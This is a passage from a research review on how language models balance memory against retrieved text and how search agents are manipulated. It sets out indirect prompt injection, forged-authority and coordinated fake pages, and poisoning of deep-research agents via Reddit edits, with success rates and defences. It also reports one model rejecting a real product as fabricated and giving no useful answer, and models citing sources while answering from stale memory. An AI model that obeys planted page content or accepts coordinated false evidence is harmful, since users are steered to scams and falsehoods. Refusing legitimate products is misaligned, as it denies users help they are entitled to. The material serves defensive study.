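Popularity also only partly predicts how firmly a model will hold to a fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact is changeable or disputed is a better predictor. Models were harder to persuade about changeable facts than about stable ones. They should be easier to persuade about changeable facts, because a recent text is most useful when the fact may have changed. In the PopQA experiment, how often editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference after accounting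 for popularity, probably because most of the questions were about fixed facts, such as who directed a film.

### Does the task need memory or the text?

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the same conflicts in several kinds of task. They found statements that each of six models consistently agreed with, then prepared passages that supported each statement, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If the statement was that asteroid debris caused the grooves on Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars and an absurd one to a dance party.

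Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When a task required the model's memory, the passage was a distraction, and a plausible one did much more damage than an absurd one. GPT-5.2's accuracy on memory tasks was:

| Passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it absurdly | 71.8% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |

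An answer counts as correct here if it matches the model's earlier position. The 55-point drop therefore measures how easily a passage overrode that position when the task called for memory, not how many factual errors the model made. Some of the disputed questions have more than one defensible answer.

When the task was to answer only from the passage, memory interfered. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it matched what the model had learned. The previous table shows models following the text 100% of the time, but those tests used single sentences with a believable wrong name. A model may repeat an unfamiliar director's name more readily than a claim that aliens held a party on Phobos.

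The same remedy can help on one task and hurt on another. Adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's position improved answers on tasks that required the passage but worsened them on tasks that required memory. Repeating the passage several times also helped on tasks that required it, and distracted the models less on memory tasks.

This also affects research on conflicts, because many studies use a language model to grade answers. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and the model under test repeated the advice as instructed. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the response agreed with the reference answer that toothache can be treated at home. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less closely than the graders agreed with each other.

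### When the current page is there but the answer is old

Models can also make the opposite error and ignore texts that are correct. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested for this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website.

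Such errors were uncommon. With its own search tool, Luna was right on 93.5% of the open questions it answered, compared with 23.3% without search. But in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, it answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening any source.

In a controlled version with seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3% when it opened one and cited it. Weaker models also tended to open fewer pages, which could account for some of this gap. A more direct test put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Most of these two models' failures therefore came from not reading the page, and few came from answering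 from memory despite having it. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 claims with the page in the prompt.

Leading models sometimes read the sources and answer from memory anyway. In a July 2026 test of scientific question answering, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 retrieved text that included a lot of irrelevant material. Both scored higher on the official measures than the team's own system, which was designed to stay close to its sources, but their answers came mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details of its answers usually didn't come from them. This does little harm if the model's memory is right, but the citation makes an answer look current even when the memory behind it is out of date.

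### What happens inside the model?

A language model processes text in layers, and Walters and colleagues used two methods to read off which answer each layer favours. They tested footballers who had changed clubs, with a prompt that stated the player's old club and included his current Wikipedia page. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly, the new club often ranked above the old one in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the end. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club ranked higher first and stayed ahead.

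The page therefore influenced the models even when they gave the old answer. It raised the new club's score but didn't lower the old club's score enough. Because the prompt stated the old club, the conflict was partly between two texts. The experiment also only observed the layers, so it doesn't prove what caused the wrong answers.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that favour each source. They have labelled some attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, as "memory heads" and others as "context heads". *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head, for example by switching it off, is an unreliable way to make a model favour the correct source.

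*MemoReason* (2026) also reviews findings that a model's internal activity can predict whether it will use its memory or the retrieved text, and that components called entropy neurons help suppress copying from the text. Switching those neurons off changed how models handled conflicts between the two sources. A developer could use such signals to detect when a model is about to ignore the text, but would still have to determine whether the text is right.

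A model can also ignore its memory when a retrieved text doesn't contradict it. Jeripity Venkata reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that in more than 60% of cases, models given a passage disregarded what they had learned, even if the passage was irrelevant to the question.

### Giving the text more weight

Context-aware decoding (CAD), an early remedy, assumes that models pay too little attention to the text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the text, then favour the tokens that the text made more likely:

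adjusted probability ∝ P(with text) × [P(with text) / P(without text)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 0, the model reads the text as usual, and a larger α gives the text more influence. In the paper's example, the model LLaMA read that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that it had won two. Suppose the probabilities were as follows:

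| Answer | Without the text | With the text | After CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 55% | 27% |
| Three | 20% | 45% | 73% |

CAD corrects the answer, but its formula doesn't depend on whether the retrieved text is true. Suppose a newer model knows about all three wins and reads a false page that lists only two. If the probabilities are the same with the answers swapped, then with CAD, a model that would have given the right answer gives the wrong one with a probability of 73%.

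The original test rewarded this behaviour by using NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a randomly substituted name, and counting the substitute as the correct answer. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, so the model repeated the planted name about four times as often. CAD also raised accuracy with the unaltered documents, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that CAD and several later methods all adjust the same quantity, the weight on the text, which they call τ (tau). Let M be the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one when the model uses only memory, and C the same log-odds when it also reads the text. After the adjustment, they become:

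log-odds of the right answer = (1 − τ)M + τC

At τ = 0 the model uses only memory, at τ = 1 it reads the text as usual, and at τ = 2 it uses CAD with α = 1. If memory is wrong and the text is right, M might be −2 and C +2, and the model gives the right answer once τ passes 0.5. If memory is right and the text is false, M might be +2 and C −2, and the model gives the wrong answer once τ passes 0.5.

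Their experiments show this trade-off. They used facts that each model either consistently knew or consistently got wrong, and raised τ from 0 to 0.75:

| Model | Accuracy when memory is wrong and the text is true | Accuracy when memory is right and the text is false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2% → 71% | 92% → 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 66% | 72% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 73% | 74% → 4% |

A fixed weighting between memory and retrieved text can work for a collection of reliable documents, such as a company's own manuals, but no single weighting handles both kinds of conflict well.

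### Adapting the weight to each conflict

Later methods adjust the weight given to the retrieved text as the model writes. *AdaCAD* (2024) measures how much the text changes the model's probabilities for the next token, and gives the text more weight when the change is larger. This fixes CAD's tendency to over-correct when memory and text already agree, which *CoCoA* (2025) points out. COIECD, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), first detects which tokens are in conflict, then favours the text for those and relies more on memory for the others. *CoCoA* combines several signs of conflict.

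These methods detect disagreement without determining which source is right. If a page falsely names Lyon as the capital of France, it disagrees strongly with the model's memory, so AdaCAD gives the page more weight.

Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which Jiang and colleagues propose, can also move back towards memory. At each token, it compares the model's highest probability with the text and without it. If the model is more certain with the text, ARR raises τ above 1, and otherwise it lowers τ below 1. The size of the change depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The averages for four small open models were:

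| Method | Memory wrong, text true | Memory right, text false | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 81.7% | 3.1% | 81.8% |
| CAD | 46.0% | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| COIECD | 65.3% | 1.1% | 62.1% |
| CoCoA | 48.4% | 0.8% | 44.6% |
| AdaCAD | 77.3% | 2.0% | 76.8% |
| ARR | 83.3% | 22.1% | 85.2% |

Without extra weight on the text, these models already followed true texts well and almost never resisted false ones, so adding weight was the wrong fix. CAD also lowered accuracy when both memory and the text were right. The scoring requires an exact match, and too much weight on the text made some models keep writing after the answer and others stop early, for example at "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark".

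ARR was the only method that preserved a useful share of correct memories, and it did so without losing accuracy on true texts in this test. It still failed on more than three-quarters of the false texts, probably because a clear false statement can make a model very certain. ARR can also reduce accuracy when the documents are reliable, as it did on Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. All of these decoding methods need the model's token probabilities, so they can't be used with services that hide those probabilities.

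### Writing down what the model remembers

Astute RAG works with such services, because it consists only of prompts. It makes the model's memory explicit before comparing it with the search results:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information.
2. It receives this passage together with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones.
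3. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are and chooses one answer.

In one example, the model was asked who plays Dave in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. From memory, it wrote that Zachary Levi does, and one retrieved passage seemed to support this, but four others named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and correctly answered Lee.

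With real search results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 54.5% from memory, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. When either the model's memory or the retrieved text was right, but not both, Astute RAG selected the right one about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not break this figure down by which source was right. In a separate test where every retrieved passage was unhelpful, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, while Astute RAG stayed close to the model's accuracy from memory.

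Removing the source labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%, so most of the benefit must come from the extra passage and the comparison. Comparing passages works well when mistakes are scattered, but agreement between pages is weaker evidence if one person planted them all. The results also come from 2024 models, and the method requires the model to judge the groups sensibly.

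### Does it help to ask the model to check?

Telling the model to check the text is simpler still, but the wording of the instruction can defeat its purpose. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *FutureBench*. They wrote true and false news-style passages for 3,629 questions about events before and after the models' knowledge cut-offs. In the Baseline prompt, they told the model to use both sources and settle any conflict with the answer it judged correct. In the Verify prompt, they told it to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain.

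| Model and events | False passage: gave the false answer, Baseline → Verify | True passage: answered correctly, Baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before the cut-off | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini, before the cut-off | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1, after the cut-off | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini, after the cut-off | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |

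For events before the cut-off, Verify made both models worse, whether the passage was true or false. GPT-5.1 accepted many more false answers, and it often declined to answer when the passage was true. Under Baseline, it had answered 958 questions correctly both when shown the true passage and when shown the false one. Under Verify, on 186 of those questions, it switched to the false answer when shown the false passage and abstained when shown the true one.

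The harm came from telling the model to answer from the passage. In a further test on 902 recent questions, giving the passage priority without any check made models accept more false answers. Adding the check reduced the number of false answers accepted by all five models tested. A check can help, but the instructions must also let the model use what it remembers.

A third prompt warned that passages might be misleading and told the model to favor its own knowledge. For the older events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than a percentage point. This is consistent with the large effect of the "use your own knowledge" instruction in the three-regime study. But Jeripity Venkata tested that instruction only with false statements, so the experiment doesn't show how many true corrections it would block.

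None of these prompts can give a model knowledge it lacks. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 accepted 92% of the false answers about events after its cut-off, more than twice its rate for older events. It had nothing in memory to compare them with, and a careful person with only one credible-looking article might have accepted them too. In such cases the model needs to find a second source or tell the user that its answer rests on a single page.

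### Training a model to judge sources

Developers could instead train a model to decide which source deserves more weight. Jeripity Venkata cites one such system, Knowledgeable-R1 (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to balance memory and text. The results will depend heavily on the training documents. Search-R1 and its successors learn from searches of Wikipedia, where a passage that answers the question is usually right. A reward based only on the final answer then favours following the text, because a model rarely scores better by going against it. CAD scored well on NQ-Swap for the same reason.

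To learn when to reject a retrieved text, the model also needs training questions where its memory is right and the text is false. But if all the texts were false, it could earn the reward by ignoring them. Wu and colleagues included both true and false documents in ClashEval because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test with only false ones.

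## How easily do manipulated web pages change a model's answer?

Retrieved text can be wrong by accident, but people also publish false pages on purpose to sell a product, spread a rumour or steal payment details. They choose which facts to falsify and can publish several pages that agree with one another.

### Hidden instructions and false evidence

Suppose someone wants search agents to recommend a worthless supplement for type 2 diabetes. They could hide instructions in a web page telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the supplement, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Or they could publish a page about a clinical trial that never took place. The second method gives the model false evidence rather than instructions, and relies on it to conclude that the supplement works.

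A model can refuse the hidden order without knowing anything about diabetes, because text on a web page has no authority over it. The invented trial is harder to deal with, because the model has to judge whether the claim is true. It can't ignore every claim it reads, since users want it to rely on information from web pages. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text doesn't teach it to recognise false evidence.

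In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in late 2025. They wrote 300 harmless questions, 60 for each of five risks, and added one unreliable page to the real search results. When the models did several rounds of research, they gave the answer the manipulator wanted in an average of 10.5% of test cases for injected instructions and 57.1% for misinformation. GPT-5 with a search tool resisted every injected instruction but remained vulnerable to other risks.

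In a simpler set-up, where the model received one set of results and answered at once, injected instructions succeeded in 55.3% of tests. Newer models are also vulnerable. *ANGLER* (2026), an October test of agents that operate websites, used an attacker that adapts its methods. Direct prompt injection succeeded about a third of the time against both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Research on planted evidence predates search agents. PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented in 2025, showed that adding a few false passages to a document collection could make a retrieval-augmented system give an answer the attacker had chosen. The attacker had to be able to add documents to that collection. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, but a search engine still has to return it for the attack to work.

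### Which kinds of false evidence work?

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) compared several kinds of manipulation using a test called SearchGEO. The test has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service and replaced one or three of up to ten real Google results with pages promoting it. No model recommended an invented product or service when all the results were real.

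Thirteen models faced six kinds of manipulation on every question, which makes 264 tests per model. The attack success rates were:

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| A false search extract for a neutral page | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
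| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| A forged authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 65.9% |
| All | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 31.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash shows the difference between instructions and evidence most clearly. When researchers hid instructions and false facts in the same parts of the page, the model followed the instruction in one of 44 tests but accepted the false fact in eight. Hidden text of either kind almost never worked on most other models, but visible false evidence often did.

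Agreement between sources is persuasive because it is normally good evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each page is right 80% of the time. If three pages agree and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1. If one person wrote all three, the odds are only 4 to 1. A model that can't tell that the pages share an author will trust them far too much.

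However, agreement between pages explains only part of the effect. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, a single unremarkable page from the apparently independent set succeeded 39% of the time, about half as often as all three together (77%). Two pages succeeded 55% of the time. Repeating the same forged authority made little difference.

The choice of model mattered more than the subject or, on average, the kind of manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product in 264 tests, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.5% of tests and the three Gemini models in 21.2% to 31.4%. Sonnet's true failure rate could still be about 1%, and nobody adapted the fake pages to fool Claude in particular.

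The pages with a forged authority and citations succeeded in 18% of tests on finance and 23% on health, but 42% on law and 66% on consumer technology. Models may know more about established treatments and investments than about the many brands of password manager. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests that turned real products in retrieved pages into fake ones. Models were more vulnerable in product categories where they lacked stable knowledge. Reasoning didn't help, and often led them to invent signs of popularity that supported the fake product.

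A manipulator can promote an existing product instead of inventing one. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote seller-controlled pages to make flawed products look better supported. The most effective rewriting raised the rate at which models recommended those products by 83.2 percentage points.

False pages can also influence an answer without getting the product recommended. Chen and colleagues compared each answer with one the same model gave from real results alone. When the forged authority and its citations didn't get the product recommended, the answer still moved noticeably towards the manipulator's goal in 15% of cases. Some of that is chance variation, but the equivalent figure for hidden instructions was only 2.5%.

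SearchGEO assumes that the search engine returns the false pages. The test program always put them in the first set of results, and included them again when the model ran closely related searches. The percentages therefore show how models respond to false pages they have found. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often models find such pages.

### A resistant model that rejected a real product

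Chen and colleagues tested whether the most resistant models were too suspicious by asking about skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. Ten of the questions were about high-stakes skills for OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant.

With only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers added three pages promoting an invented skill, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill every time and gave the command to install it.

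GPT-5.4-mini's good result in the main test may therefore have come partly from its memory. It averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mostly on what it already knew. This would protect it on familiar subjects but not on new kinds of software. Across three families of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

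Claude's excessive suspicion seems to have been specific to OpenClaw. It rejected none of 11 other genuine products, three of them in the Hermes Agent family. The size of the risk also mattered, as Claude no longer rejected OpenClaw in four scenarios where the skill could only read information. It still gave no useful answer in three of those four. The experiment is too small to show how often Claude rejects real products in general.

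### How often does an agent find the false page?

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, first posted May 2026) measures how often research agents retrieve pages that ordinary users can post on or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, instead of assuming that an agent will find the false page. The Cornell Tech researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved.

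Each system makes many searches per question, but this may not protect it from a single bad page, because different questions on the same topic often led to the same pages. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every system retrieved some user-generated page for more than one question, and OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions.

The researchers didn't change any live website. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or business. The results with one altered page per topic were:

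| System | Received the altered page | Cited it | Named the invented entity | Named it, if the page was received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Over all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the altered page and 22–37% named the invented entity. Among only the runs where the system received the altered page, 38–51% of reports named the entity, as the last column shows. The paper's abstract, however, describes that 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the added text.

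Even the lower figures probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with one comment. The researchers chose the page each system had retrieved most often in earlier runs, which an outsider could only estimate from ordinary searches. They also added the words directly to a search extract of about 25 words, whereas a real search engine might leave them out. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports.

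The effect also appeared when the systems read whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts. In this test, up to three of the threads had about 130 words added to the end. The added text was less than 4% of everything the systems retrieved, but they named the invented entity in 18% to 31% of all reports.

The rate was lower on a more varied set of questions. After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit reported real manipulation of this kind. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from related forums. It received the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports.

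Newer evidence from the live web suggests that agents can easily find a recently published page. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) published help pages for 56 coding tasks on independent websites and let an agent search freely. The agent found the relevant page in 46 tasks and followed it in 43. The pages contained only genuine help, so the results don't show how often an agent would follow a deceptive page. Specialised coding problems also probably have fewer competing pages than questions about restaurants or antivirus software.

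### What the Cornell study measured on commercial products

The Cornell researchers asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions and counted which sources the reports cited. They did not attack either product, because they couldn't alter what the companies' servers retrieve without publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). The researchers consider Gemini potentially vulnerable to planted text because it often cited the same user-generated pages for different questions, though its underlying model might still ignore such text. OpenAI's system could also be vulnerable despite its low figure, because a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

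The researchers ran the full attack only on the three open-source systems, as Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* correctly reports. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* says a 13-word snippet is often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which the study doesn't show.

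### Does more searching help?

Each additional search can return a planted page, but it can also return legitimate pages that contradict one. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable model in their tests. Attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time when the model received one set of results and answered at once, 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% when it was part of a deep-research system.

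Much of this difference came from how many searches the model made. Raising the maximum from three to nine changed little when the model could stop whenever it liked, because it usually stopped early. Requiring it to use every search made a large difference:

| Searches allowed or required | Model may stop early | Model must use every search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 43.7% |
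| 9 | 74.3% | 36.7% |

The test favours extra searching, because the false page appeared only in the first set of results and every later search returned genuine pages. A manipulator with pages on several related subjects could affect the later searches too, as SearchGEO assumes. In SearchGEO, the number of searches didn't predict resistance to manipulation well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches and failed in 9.1% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 and never failed. Claude often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the others.

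The success rates in SafeSearch are also high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only tests in which the false page had fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also set the events after the models' knowledge cut-offs, so the models could rarely contradict the false pages from memory. The rates are better for comparing models and set-ups than for estimating how often users receive bad answers. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool, still failed in 4.6% of tests.

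### Do warnings and filters help?

Chen and colleagues tested two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. The first was a set of defensive instructions, which told the model to examine sources, require two or three independent ones before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The second was to run the model inside OpenClaw with nearly standard settings. The overall attack success rates were:

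| Model | No defence | Defensive instructions | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The instructions stopped every manipulation that used hidden text or false extracts, but those had rarely worked without the instructions. The instructions lowered MiniMax's failure rate against a forged authority with supporting citations from 45.5% to 25.0%, while Gemini's rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%. Asking for two or three independent sources may not help much when three fake pages appear to meet that requirement.

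When the models faced a single page with forged authority, OpenClaw raised Gemini's failure rate from 27.3% to 59.1% but lowered the rates of the other two models. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused this. They also had to tell the models to search, because MiniMax searched in only 0.3% of tests without that instruction.

In SafeSearch, a general reminder that websites may be unreliable had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results first worked better, catching 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halving the attack success rate for the two agents tested. The same model was usually misled by such pages when it answered the question itself, so it doesn't always use its ability to spot them. The pages were fairly easy to spot because Dong and colleagues hadn't tried to make them inconspicuous.

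Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler filters. A common defence discards text with high perplexity, meaning text that is hard for a language model to predict. This can catch the garbled text from some older attacks. But the planted text in the Cornell study was more fluent than real posts, so the filter would discard genuine comments first. Even when they reversed the filters, the three measures they tried had AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

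They then checked whether a manipulated report looks unusual. On average, a manipulated report was more similar to a clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. Reports on different questions naturally differ, so this comparison may have made the manipulation look harder to detect than it is. Comparing several clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. A real defender also wouldn't know which report was clean.

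Blocking eight user-generated sites stopped the attack completely. According to the abstract, blocking them also degrades the reports, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score doesn't measure the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for questions about restaurants or cancelling a subscription. Blocking these sites doesn't protect against false pages on other sites, such as those in SearchGEO.

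Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much either. On consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers that recommended an invented product. The models gave these answers an average of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that didn't know about the manipulation gave the same answers 0.30.

### Cases from 2026

In June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes answers to search queries, stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Press reports linked the story to a Reddit group whose members had made it up. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The alleged deaths were too recent for a model to check from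 memory, but a search of major news sites should have raised doubts.

Chatbots have also sent shoppers to fraudulent stores. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*) and examined 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Sites that impersonated retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

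These figures don't show how many of the stores were designed to attract chatbots, since a fake store can also appear in ordinary search results and deceive shoppers. In another case, scammers copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that had stopped trading independently, and the copies appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports only that researchers suspect deliberate manipulation of AI systems.

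404 Media reports that companies sell the placement of brands in Reddit discussions as a way to change AI search results. A moderator of the r/biohackers forum described a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to the app once the thread had attracted comments. The moderator suspected that the app's creators were behind the thread and deleted it. Reddit responded that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content. Nobody in these accounts measured how often such posts changed a chatbot's answer.

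Chatbots do better when reliable pages also cover the subject. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test of six chatbots with web access, run with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread online. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries on search pages did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

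NewsGuard had published or prepared fact-checks of all 15 stories, but an invented supplement or a newly cloned shop may have no honest coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

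## How can a system limit the damage from manipulated sources?

A planted page can mislead a model only if the model retrieves it, so one possible defence is to search less, and the decision rule can show when that makes sense. Let q be the chance that a search returns a planted page, and a the chance that the model then adopts its false claim. If the model would otherwise be right with probability r after searching, manipulation lowers that probability to r(1 − qa).

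Suppose a model is right 85% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search free of manipulation. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and each search loses 0.1. Without manipulation, searching scores 0.70 on average and answering from memory scores 0.40. Searching stops being worthwhile once planted pages mislead the model in more than about 7.9% of searches. That rate is the share of searches that return a planted page multiplied by the chance that the model accepts the page's claim. In the SearchGEO tests by Chen and colleagues, that chance was 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, which should therefore answer from memory if more than about 25% of its searches return a planted page. For GPT-5.4-mini, the chance was 0.8%, so searching would score higher than memory even if every search returned a planted page.

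The threshold also depends on how good the model's memory is and how much harm the manipulator does:

| Situation | Searching stops paying when qa passes | Value of q if a = 0.314 |
|---|---|---|
| Good memory (p = 0.85) | 0.079 | 25% |
| Weak memory (p = 0.60), so the alternative is to decline | 0.184 | 59% |
| Good memory, but a manipulated answer costs 10 points instead of 3 | 0.028 | 9% |

These values of a come from questions that asked for recommendations, so the results are only illustrative. Podqi's test of shopping advice, described earlier, suggests that qa on the real web was roughly 0.09 for Perplexity, 0.05 for ChatGPT and 0.02 for Gemini, assuming all three were equally likely to recommend the dubious stores they included. Some of those values are near the thresholds, but a model's memory doesn't contain today's prices or which shops are still trading, so searching less would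 not help shoppers much.

It is usually better to lower q, by keeping planted pages out of the search results, or a, by changing how the model uses them. Either kind of defence can also lower r if it discards true pages.

### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so one malicious passage can affect how it reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a method called RobustRAG that keeps them apart:

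1. The system divides the passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately.
3. The system counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose a system takes a majority vote over nine passages, and the right answer leads 7 to 2. If a manipulator replaces two of the seven passages that support it, the right answer still wins 5 to 4. Replacing a third reverses the result. Each planted passage counts for only one vote, however persuasive it is, so researchers can prove that some answers will survive any attack of a given size.

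RobustRAG answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could guarantee a right answer whatever the planted text contained. Their tests mostly allowed one planted passage among ten. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

Voting works only if useful true passages outnumber planted ones, and obscure questions may have only one or two. It also works badly when honest sources disagree. If seven honest reviews of password managers split their votes among four products, with no more than two votes each, three planted pages can win. Voting is also a poor fit for questions that require facts from two pages, since they are hard to answer from either page alone.

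### Keeping the pages that agree

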